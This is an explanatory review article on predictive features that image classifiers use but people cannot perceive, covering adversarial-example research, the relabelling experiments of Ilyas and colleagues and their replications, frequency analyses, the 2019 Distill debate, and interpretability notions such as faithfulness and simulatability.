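# Predictive features that AI models use and people cannot perceive, and whether they can be explained

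## What does it mean for a model to use a feature that people cannot perceive?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers write the layers and the training procedure, but training produces the rules that the finished network (the model) uses to tell one label from another. Those rules sometimes use patterns that people cannot see, have never noticed or have no word for. For example, networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors could not do. Researchers disagree about how common such patterns are and whether anyone can explain them without misdescribing the model.

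### Why training does not favour human signals

A neural network starts with random settings, called weights. Engineers show it many examples whose right answers they already know, score its outputs with a formula (the loss) that rises as the answers get worse, and adjust every weight slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, they test the network on examples they had held back. Nobody tells the network to look for particular features, such as ears or whiskers. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), a plain-language introduction, describes networks as finding patterns that people afterwards perceive as features. Sometimes, though, people do not perceive the patterns even after the network has found them.

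*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from inputs to numbers, whether or not people can perceive it. How furry an image looks is a feature if a formula can measure it, and so is the average of every third pixel. Suppose a task has two labels, +1 for cat and −1 for dog, and each feature f is rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The usefulness of f is then E[y · f(x)], the average over the data of the label times the feature. A feature that only takes the values +1 and −1, and agrees with the label on 75% of images, scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A feature unrelated to the label scores 0. A feature is predictive if it still correlates with the right answer on new data from the same source.

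The classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider expands as follows:

−E[y · (b + Σ w · f(x))] = −b · E[y] − Σ w · E[y · f(x)]

The right-hand side depends on each feature only through its usefulness, not on whether a person could see or name it. Ilyas and colleagues note that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Real losses are more complicated than this one, and a network's architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others, so training is not perfectly neutral, but the features it favors need not be ones that people can easily see.

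### Features inside the model

An image has many features that predict its label but that the model never computes. To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher usually has to look at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given input. A layer with 768 units produces 768 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions in that space. If an input contains two features with strengths x₁ and x₂, the layer's activations are roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. The classic example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

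A direction fits the earlier definition of a feature as a function from inputs to numbers, because measuring how far an input's activations extend along it gives one number per input. It is not settled how many of a network's concepts are best described as directions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong hypothesis, that directions are the best description of every concept in a network, from a weak one, that this holds for only some concepts.

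Researchers also disagree about what "feature" means. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to define a feature as a property that people understand, because if AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, discovered an important chemical structure, people might well not understand it at first. Barez and colleagues define features in terms of concepts that people can interpret. Under that definition, a hidden feature is almost a contradiction, so asking about hidden features requires a broader one.

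The most common tool for looking inside a model is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations to find out what information they hold. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a sentence is a question, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take two further requirements from work by Jacqueline Harding. Removing the information should make the model worse at its task, and adding it to the activations for an input where it doesn't belong should push the model towards the corresponding mistake. Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activations into thousands of directions, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has one meaning. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require them to guess in advance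 what to look for.

A saliency map is a picture marking which parts of an input most affected the output. One common method calculates how much the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that some barely respond to the model's parameters. A further drawback with hidden features is that the map may highlight a patch of the image where the viewer sees nothing unusual.

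Researchers often measure how well a model or a probe separates two groups by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A model with an AUC of 0.9 for a disease scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one nine times in ten.

### How a feature can be hidden

Some features are too faint or too spread out for people to perceive. If one of two copies of a photograph is brighter by a single step on the usual 256-level scale, they look identical, but a program can tell them apart by averaging the pixels. The program has an advantage because it combines information from many pixels. If 10,000 independent cues each point to the right answer 51% of the time, a single cue is nearly useless, but a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time. Real pixels are not independent, so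 the actual gain is smaller.

Other features are visible, but nobody has noticed or named them. Many clocks with Roman numerals show four as IIII instead of IV, and people who have used such a clock for years can be surprised to learn this. They can see the numeral but never had a reason to pay attention to how it was written.

A feature can also combine familiar parts in a way that nobody holds in mind. Anyone can read a bank card number, but hardly anyone can tell at a glance whether it could be real. A shopping website tests this by doubling every second digit, adding up all the resulting digits and checking whether the total divides by ten. This lets it catch a mistyped digit before contacting the bank. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) extracted chess concepts from the self-taught program AlphaZero, and these too seem often to combine known ideas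 in ways that depart from traditional principles.

A person would need an instrument for the photograph, someone to point out the clock, and a written rule for the card number. When a model beats people at a task, researchers often do not know at first which of these kinds of help people would need.

### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

Nobody can tell that a card number is valid just by looking at it, but anyone who can add can understand the rule for checking it and work out on paper whether a website will accept the number. Someone who has used a spam filter for years may be good at predicting which emails it will block without knowing what it responds to. Calling a feature "interpretable" can therefore mean at least three things: that a person can perceive it, that a person can understand a description of it, or that a person can predict what the model will do with it.

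*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether people could predict where a feature of an image model would fire and whether they could describe it. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activate it, heat maps of where it fires and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task they clicked where they expected the feature to fire on a new image. In the other they described in words what it represented and rated their confidence. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people, on six models. People can predict where a feature will fire without being able to describe it, but models that scored higher on one task also tended to score higher on the other. The correlation between click scores and how well descriptions fitted the images was 0.84, although six models is a small sample.

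Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their results. Their average confidence was highest for DINOv2, a model that Meta trained without labels, at 3.68 on a five-point scale. But DINOv2 ranked last of the six models on both the clicking task and the agreement between participants' descriptions.

Earlier researchers had shown people images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it. In a control experiment in the same study, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images that activated the feature moderately and carried almost no information about it. Participants were expected to score 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on another, apparently by working out what the feature did not respond to and eliminating the wrong answer. A correct prediction about a feature is therefore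 weak evidence that a person understands it.

Predicting the model's final answer, which researchers call simulatability, is another separate task. In a study of bird identification, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a participant as successful when their choice matches the model's, whether or not the model is right. Someone can identify the bird correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake. A flawless birdwatcher, however, will predict a 95%-accurate model 95% of the time just by naming the birds, without any explanation of the model. Barez and colleagues therefore propose scoring an explanation by subtracting people's accuracy at predicting the model without it from their accuracy with it.

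*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) draws on a further distinction by Hase and Bansal, between forward and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person already knows the output for an input and predicts how the model will respond after someone alters that input. The counterfactual test seems harder for hidden features because the altered input may look exactly like the original, so the person can rely only on the explanation.

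### Concepts that people may lack

To understand a description, a person must have the concepts in it or be able to acquire them. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps its holder solve a task and contains no irrelevant information. In their example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. Their practical test for a concept is whether teaching it to another agent helps that agent with a task. Many features would fail this test, such as a brightness difference peculiar to one batch of photographs, which is useful for prediction only within that batch.

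A machine-only concept is one that a model uses and people do not have, at least not yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a separate term, "alien concept", for a machine concept that is effectively impossible to translate into human terms. The two are easy to confuse. A comparison with what people currently know can show that they lack a concept, but showing that they could never acquire it would take an argument about every possible explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks contain few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour, and acknowledge that they offer no argument for this.

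### Faithful and human-meaningful explanations

A faithful explanation describes what the model computes, and does not merely fit its answers. Suppose two people multiply 18 by 5. One adds 18 five times, and the other halves 18 and multiplies by ten. "Repeated addition" predicts both people's answers perfectly but describes only the first person's method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, requires the intermediate steps of the explanation to closely match the model's activations layer by layer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) relays the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a person standing in for the program that predicts the outputs. That view can hold only for behavioural faithfulness, since a person can predict every product correctly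 while wrongly believing that both people used repeated addition.

A human-meaningful explanation is one a person can understand and use to predict or judge the model. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful, but a reader can't understand it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems logical to its audience, whether or not it reflects what the model did. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate how understandable their explanations are but pay less attention to whether they are true of the model, which rewards persuasiveness.

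If a model relies on a faint pattern spread across an image, an explanation that mentions only visible things will read well but leave out the real reason for the model's output. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that better explanation methods alone cannot produce explanations that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model, because this depends on how engineers trained the model.

### What accuracy leaves open

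A hidden feature may be a discovery, a regularity in the world that people had missed. It may instead be a shortcut, which predicts the answer in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the task and fails elsewhere. For example, if the hospital with the sickest patients uses a particular brand of scanner, the faint pattern that brand leaves in its images will predict illness in that dataset. That pattern is also an artefact, which means it comes from the instrument, the processing or the network rather than the patient's body.

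The feature may instead be a danger. A non-robust feature is a predictive feature whose link to the answer can be reversed by a change to the input too small for people to notice. In the notation above, E[y · f(x)] is positive on ordinary inputs but falls below zero once an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each one. An input altered in this way so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. A feature can be both a discovery and a danger, since a real regularity can also be easy to tamper with.

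All of these raise the score on held-back examples from the same source, which is what makes them predictive. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour can differ completely inside, with one relying on features that carry over to new situations and the other on brittle shortcuts. In the scanner example, the model could be 95% accurate at the first hospital whether it had found a sign of disease or the maker's signature. The doctors there could find out which only by testing it on another hospital's scans, altering the images or examining the model's activations.

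## Do image classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

The clearest evidence that they do comes from adversarial examples. A program that has access to a classifier's weights can calculate which tiny pixel changes would most raise the classifier's score for a wrong answer. Those changes can switch its answer from "cat" to "dog", both with high confidence, while a person still sees the same cat. Researchers used to treat such failures mostly as accidents caused by the huge number of pixels in an image or by chance patterns in the training data. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the changes often alter real signals, which predict the right answer on new photographs but are too faint for people to see. If so, a classifier trained on the faint signals alone should work on ordinary photographs, and they set out to build one.

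### How faint signals can beat a visible one

Ilyas and colleagues give each feature two scores. The first is its usefulness, E[y · f(x)], and a feature is ρ-useful if this is at least ρ. The second is the same average after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image. A feature is γ-robustly useful if

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature passes the first test for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes the adversary may make, and researchers usually allow only changes that people would not notice.

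*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy dataset to show how much such features can matter. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one visible feature and many faint ones. The visible feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. The sign of a single faint feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, because the independent noise mostly cancels out. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on this average more than on the visible feature.

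Now an adversary shifts every faint value by 0.06 against the label, which is small compared with the ordinary scatter of 1. The means move from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift turns a visible feature value of 1 into 0.94, leaving its sign and the 95% accuracy unchanged. Under attack, the usefulness of the rescaled average of the faint features falls from about 0.95 to −0.95, while that of the visible feature falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

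Any highly accurate classifier would have this problem on this dataset. Suppose a classifier is wrong on only 1% of examples. The visible feature indicates the wrong class in 5% of examples, so the classifier must follow the faint features in at least four-fifths of these. The attack makes the faint features disagree with the visible one in the other 95% of examples, which then look exactly like the first 5%. The classifier again follows the faint features at least four-fifths of the time, but they are now wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in general, if the visible feature is right with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of e has an accuracy under attack of at most e · p/(1 − p).

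Photographs may not behave like this toy dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one. Still, some evidence suggests that the toy dataset resembles real data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained simple classifiers on images of handwritten digits, ordinary training gave weight even to features that were only weakly correlated with the correct label. Including more of these features raised accuracy and lowered robustness.

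### Filtering the faint signals out of a dataset

Nobody can list all the features of a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to decide which ones to keep. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. They first produced a robust network by adversarial training, which means training on the worst permitted alteration of each image. They then built a "robustified" training set from the original one:

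1. Run an image x through the robust network and record the activations of the last layer before the answer.
2. Pick another training image at random, regardless of its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of the random image, over 1,000 small steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Save the result with the label of x.

The new image shares with x the features that the robust network responds to. The rest comes from the random image, so it should be unrelated to the label. The researchers trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without an adversary, and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

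| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Under attack, limit 0.25 | Under attack, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The limits are straight-line distances between the original and altered images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly would shift each value by about two levels out of 256.

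A network given ordinary training on the robustified images scored 48.2% under the weaker attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original images. So part of the fragility comes from the data, and changing the data can reduce it. The control images mostly resemble the random pictures they started from, so most of their labels would look wrong to a person, but a network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Training other network designs on the rebuilt images gave the same results, which suggests that the images don't simply contain the original network's weights in another form.

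The filtering was incomplete. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network scored 84.5% on unaltered photographs, but 42.2% when an adversarial attack could change each colour value by up to three steps out of 255. At eight steps it scored 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. They conclude that robustified images still contain non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up.

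### Training on labels that look wrong

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left the visible content of the images alone and made it useless as a guide to the right answer. The steps were:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target label.
3. Alter the image slightly, within the 0.5 limit for CIFAR-10, so that the network classifies it as the target.
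4. Save the altered image with the target label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

They chose the targets at random in one version of the training set. In the other, they used a fixed rule that moved every label one place down the list, so that every cat became a "deer" and every truck an "aeroplane". The alterations are nearly invisible, so a person looking at either set sees ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, apart from a few in the random version that are right by chance. A person would learn nothing about the categories from the random version, and would learn to call cats deer from the fixed one.

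They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. The networks scored as follows on unaltered test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories in Restricted ImageNet. If the test photographs follow the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But neither training set would lead a network to do that, because random targets make all nine labels equally common and the fixed rule gives every dog some other label.

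The fixed-target scores are better evidence than the random-target scores, although they are lower. With random targets, the visible content starts out unrelated to the labels, but altering the images may create a weak link. Altering a picture of a cat towards "ship" might make it look very slightly more like a ship, and a network could learn from many such changes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and cite a test by Gabriel Goh, which found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy.

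With fixed targets, the visible content of the training images perfectly predicts their labels, but it leads to wrong answers on the test images. A network that relied on it would call every test cat a "deer" and score close to zero. Learning the visible shapes can therefore only lower the score, so the 43.7% must come from patterns the network learned from the alterations.

The same study includes a control for this argument. The network trained with fixed targets gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, on 16.2% of ordinary test photographs. For the control, Ilyas and colleagues altered the images using a robust network, which responds much less to faint patterns, so altering images to fool it should add few of them. A network trained on these images gave the right label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, because without a strong hidden signal it had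 learned to match the visible shapes to the shifted labels. The random-target version of this control still scored 25.2%, well above chance, which is consistent with the concern about leakage.

Researchers had reused the CIFAR-10 test photographs for years, so good scores on them might partly reflect designs tuned to those images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment in 2026 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. The fixed-target score is ten points lower than in the original experiment but still more than three times chance. Their replication supports the 2019 result, but they used the same network design, ResNet-50, and the same small photographs, so it doesn't show how far the result extends to today's larger vision models.

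### Why one alteration fools many networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, even if they have a different design and learned from different images. This is called transfer, and we would expect it if adversarial examples exploit signals in the data, but not if each one exploits a quirk in a single network's weights. In the toy dataset above, any highly accurate classifier has to rely on the faint features, so an adversary who shifts them against the label will fool all such classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that transfer between real networks might have the same cause.

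Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five network architectures on the fixed-target images, which they had made by fooling a ResNet-50. An architecture that scores well after this training must be good at learning the faint patterns that ResNet-50 uses. They also trained each architecture normally and measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target images were also fooled more often. The result was similar when they counted an attack as successful only if the normally trained network gave the label the attacker had aimed for. The test covered only five architectures, which differ in other ways that might affect both measurements.

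To test alterations that don't transfer, Crawford and colleagues repeated an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran. They altered images to fool one network but not other copies of it trained from different random starting weights, then used these images for the relabelling experiment. The new networks scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets, about the same as guessing. So the alterations that transfer seem to be the ones that carry information about the categories, while some adversarial examples carry almost none. The existence of such examples has become a central objection to the 2019 account.

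### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which they could calculate the vulnerability exactly. Each of the two classes is a normally distributed cloud of points, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. Both clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier assigns a point x to a class by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the clouds are narrow, because a small step there crosses many standard deviations. The adversary's limit is a straight-line distance, which is a rough substitute for how different two images look to a person and treats all directions alike.

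Suppose there are only two directions. In the wide one, the centres are at +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. In the narrow one, the centres are at +0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Either direction alone would give the right answer about 97.7% of the time. The classifier's weight for each direction is the positive centre divided by the variance, which is 4 for the wide direction and 40 for the narrow one.

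A point at the centre of the positive cloud scores 4 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 8. Moving it 0.3 against its label in the wide direction lowers the score to 6.8 and leaves the answer unchanged, but moving it the same distance in the narrow direction gives 4 × 1 + 40 × (−0.2) = −4, which flips the answer. The narrow direction is therefore a non-robust feature, although it is as good as the wide one for a classifier that only has to be accurate.

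To get an exact result, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a penalty C on large changes. In d dimensions, the adversary then adds the following amount to the classifier's loss:

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

A direction with variance s contributes (Cs/(Cs − 1))² to the trace, and this contribution grows without limit as s shrinks towards 1/C. For a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the clouds are round, which is when the distance measure defined by the data matches the adversary's up to scale. Adversarial training moves the classifier part of the way towards this case by leaving the centres unchanged but making the classifier model the clouds as rounder than they are.

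On this view, an image classifier is vulnerable along any informative direction in which its data vary little by human standards. Real images are much more complicated than two normal distributions, so the model shows how such a mismatch could arise but not how large it is in photographs.

### Is the hidden signal in the fine detail?

Researchers have long suggested that the hidden patterns lie in an image's fine detail. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry its broad shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves change within a few pixels and carry fine detail, such as sharp edges and grain.

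Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 photographs into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight photographs for which a network classified the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, and barely anything can be made out in the high-frequency part. Wang, Wu and colleagues selected these eight photographs to illustrate the effect, so the photographs can't be used to estimate how common it is.

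In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried something similar on ImageNet. They filtered out so much low-frequency content that they had to rescale the images before a person could see anything in them. Networks trained and tested on these images were right about half the time, compared with 76% for a standard network on full photographs and 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With the opposite filter, which left only simple blobs of colour, accuracy stayed above 30%. Yin and colleagues thought that the nearly invisible detail was probably related to the non-robust features in the relabelling experiments.

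Another experiment by Wang, Wu and their co-authors seems to show the opposite. They trained networks on either the low-frequency or the high-frequency part of CIFAR-10 images, then tested them on full photographs. The low-frequency network scored 75%, and the high-frequency network scored 10%, no better than chance. The result probably differs from the ImageNet one because the ImageNet test used images filtered like those in training, whereas the high-frequency CIFAR-10 network was tested on full photographs dominated by low-frequency content it had never seen. Apparently, fine detail can contain enough information to classify a photograph, but a network trained only on that detail may be unable to use it when the rest of the image is present.

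Adversarial examples also depend on more than fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that alterations made against an ordinary network contain relatively more high-frequency content, or fine detail, than natural images do, but that noise at almost any frequency except the lowest disturbs such a network. Alterations made against an adversarially trained network had a mix of frequencies much like that of natural images. This would explain why JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, failed as a defence.

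More recent networks also rely on narrow sets of frequencies, but these are often a different kind of hidden feature. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) found small sets of frequencies, about 5% of the total, that were enough for a network to recognise a category. These appeared in both convolutional networks, the older standard design, and transformers, the design behind most language models. One convolutional network recognised 66% of full photographs of window screens, but 94% of the same photographs when they were reduced to the frequencies it relied on. Most of the frequency sets corresponded to textures. Networks were more accurate under adversarial attack on categories with these patterns than on other categories, so relying on an unexpected set of frequencies does not necessarily make a network fragile. According to earlier work summarised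 in *Beyond Compression* (2026), transformers weaken high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from layer to layer, so findings from convolutional networks may not fully apply to them.

People rely on some frequencies more than others too. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) compared 14 people with 76 networks by adding noise in different frequency bands to low-contrast grey photographs. Noise interfered most with human recognition at frequencies of 28 to 56 cycles (wave repetitions) across the image. Networks tended to use a wider range, and those that relied more on the human band were harder to fool. This made it plausible that networks are fragile because they rely on frequencies outside the human band.

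*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. The researchers first studied networks trained partly to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex, which makes networks somewhat more robust. Across these and several control networks, reliance on the human band correlated almost perfectly with gains in robustness (rank correlation 0.98). They then pushed new networks towards a chosen band by scrambling the structure outside it in the training images. Pushing them towards the human band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Pushing them towards low frequencies helped only modestly, even though it shifted the networks' frequency use far more than training on the brain recordings had. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning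 more human-like representations, and that the extra robustness comes mainly from something else.

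## Are these patterns real, and are people blind to them?

If a network learns from wrongly labelled photographs and then classifies ordinary ones correctly, it must have learned some feature that predicts the correct label. That feature could be a property of the cats and ships in the photographs, or it could come from the way one kind of network processes pictures of them. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, several with new experiments, along with the team's replies.

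The replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describe two possible worlds. In World 1, a classifier relies partly on patterns that are useless for classifying new photographs, and an adversary exploits these mistakes, which better training would eventually remove. In World 2, the adversary flips patterns that help to classify new photographs. The relabelling experiments are evidence that World 1 is not the full explanation, because a network that learned only useless patterns from the altered images would have failed on ordinary ones.

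### Adversarial examples that carry no signal

Nakkiran (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, while others exploit flaws in a particular network. Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards a wrong answer while keeping ten others, of the same design but with different starting weights, on the right one. When each colour value could change by at most 8 steps out of 255, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

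Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with both kinds of alteration. As before, a network that gives the shifted label has learned the visible shapes.

| Alterations | Limit | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 steps per colour value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Made not to transfer | 8 steps per colour value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary | Straight-line distance 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
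| Made not to transfer | Straight-line distance 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The ordinary alterations taught the new network about the real categories, but those that don't transfer taught it almost nothing about them. In one of their replies, Engstrom and colleagues stress that networks trained on the fixed-target images follow the hidden patterns more than the visible ones. This was true in their own experiment and, narrowly, in Nakkiran's third row, but in the first row the network followed the visible shapes more. How much a network relies on the hidden patterns over the visible ones seems to depend on how the attack is limited.

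A second experiment made a network fragile using data that contained no hidden patterns. The images were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can separate the black images from the white ones perfectly even if an adversary shifts every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

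Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They said they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. They claim that removing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because networks would still learn fragile patterns that happen to work. This claim is much weaker than the title of the 2019 paper suggests, but the experiments support it.

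### How many are bugs?

In 2026, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the mixture of bugs and features. They attacked one network and showed the original and altered images to four other copies trained from different starting weights. Their score is the change in the copies' average answer divided by the change they would show between ordinary photographs of the two categories. A score near 0 means the attack has probably found a blind spot in the one network, which is a bug, while a score near 1 means it has altered a feature that all the copies use.

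The proportions depend on the size of the attack. Among successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% scored below 0.1 when each colour value could move by one step out of 255. The share fell to 39.6% at three steps, 14.5% at five and 0.2% at eight. Exploiting bugs apparently takes smaller changes, but an attacker who can make larger ones mostly ends up changing shared patterns.

The two kinds also behave differently. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the wrong label the attacker wanted. Of the examples made not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work when slightly changed, removed many of the bugs. At one step, the share scoring below 0.1 dropped from 64.3%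 to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

This is the best evidence so far that there are two weaknesses with different remedies, although Crawford and colleagues think that real examples lie on a continuum between them. The four copies had the same design, training data and training method as the attacked network, so a high score on this measure shows that such networks share a pattern, but it can't show that the pattern is a real feature of cats.

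### Leaks, and lessons copied from another network

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the random-target result could come from visible features leaking into the altered images. Goh trained a simple classifier on the images with random targets, using only ten weighted sums of pixels that were provably robust to small changes. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

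That is about a quarter of the margin over guessing that Ilyas and colleagues reported for a full network, which scored 63.3%. It is also a lower bound, because more complicated robust features could leak as well. On the fixed-target images the same classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, as expected if the visible features point to the wrong answers. Goh concluded that the random-target result needs caution and that the fixed-target result is more reliable, and Ilyas and colleagues agreed.

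Another worry is that the new network simply copies the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Wallace kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong, with their wrong labels and unaltered pixels. A new network trained only on these images classified 49.7% of the real test images correctly. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these pictures classified 91% of real digits correctly.

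So wrong labels can carry a lot of information about the network that produced them, and another network can learn from them without any adversarial alteration. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label will learn that green suggests frogs, which is useful on real photographs. They also point to Nakkiran's examples, whose labels matched the attacked network's answers just as well, but from which a new network learned nothing useful. They seem right that the information is real. But people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the learned pattern is hidden from them. The argument that it is hidden rests on the fixed targets.

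The definition of a non-robust feature also has a flaw. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh showed that mixing a robust, predictive feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that counts as both predictive and fragile, even though everything predictive in it comes from the robust part. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and the fragile one is noise that an adversary can shift by two standard deviations. Adding them and rescaling gives a usefulness of 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, which falls to about −0.78 under attack.

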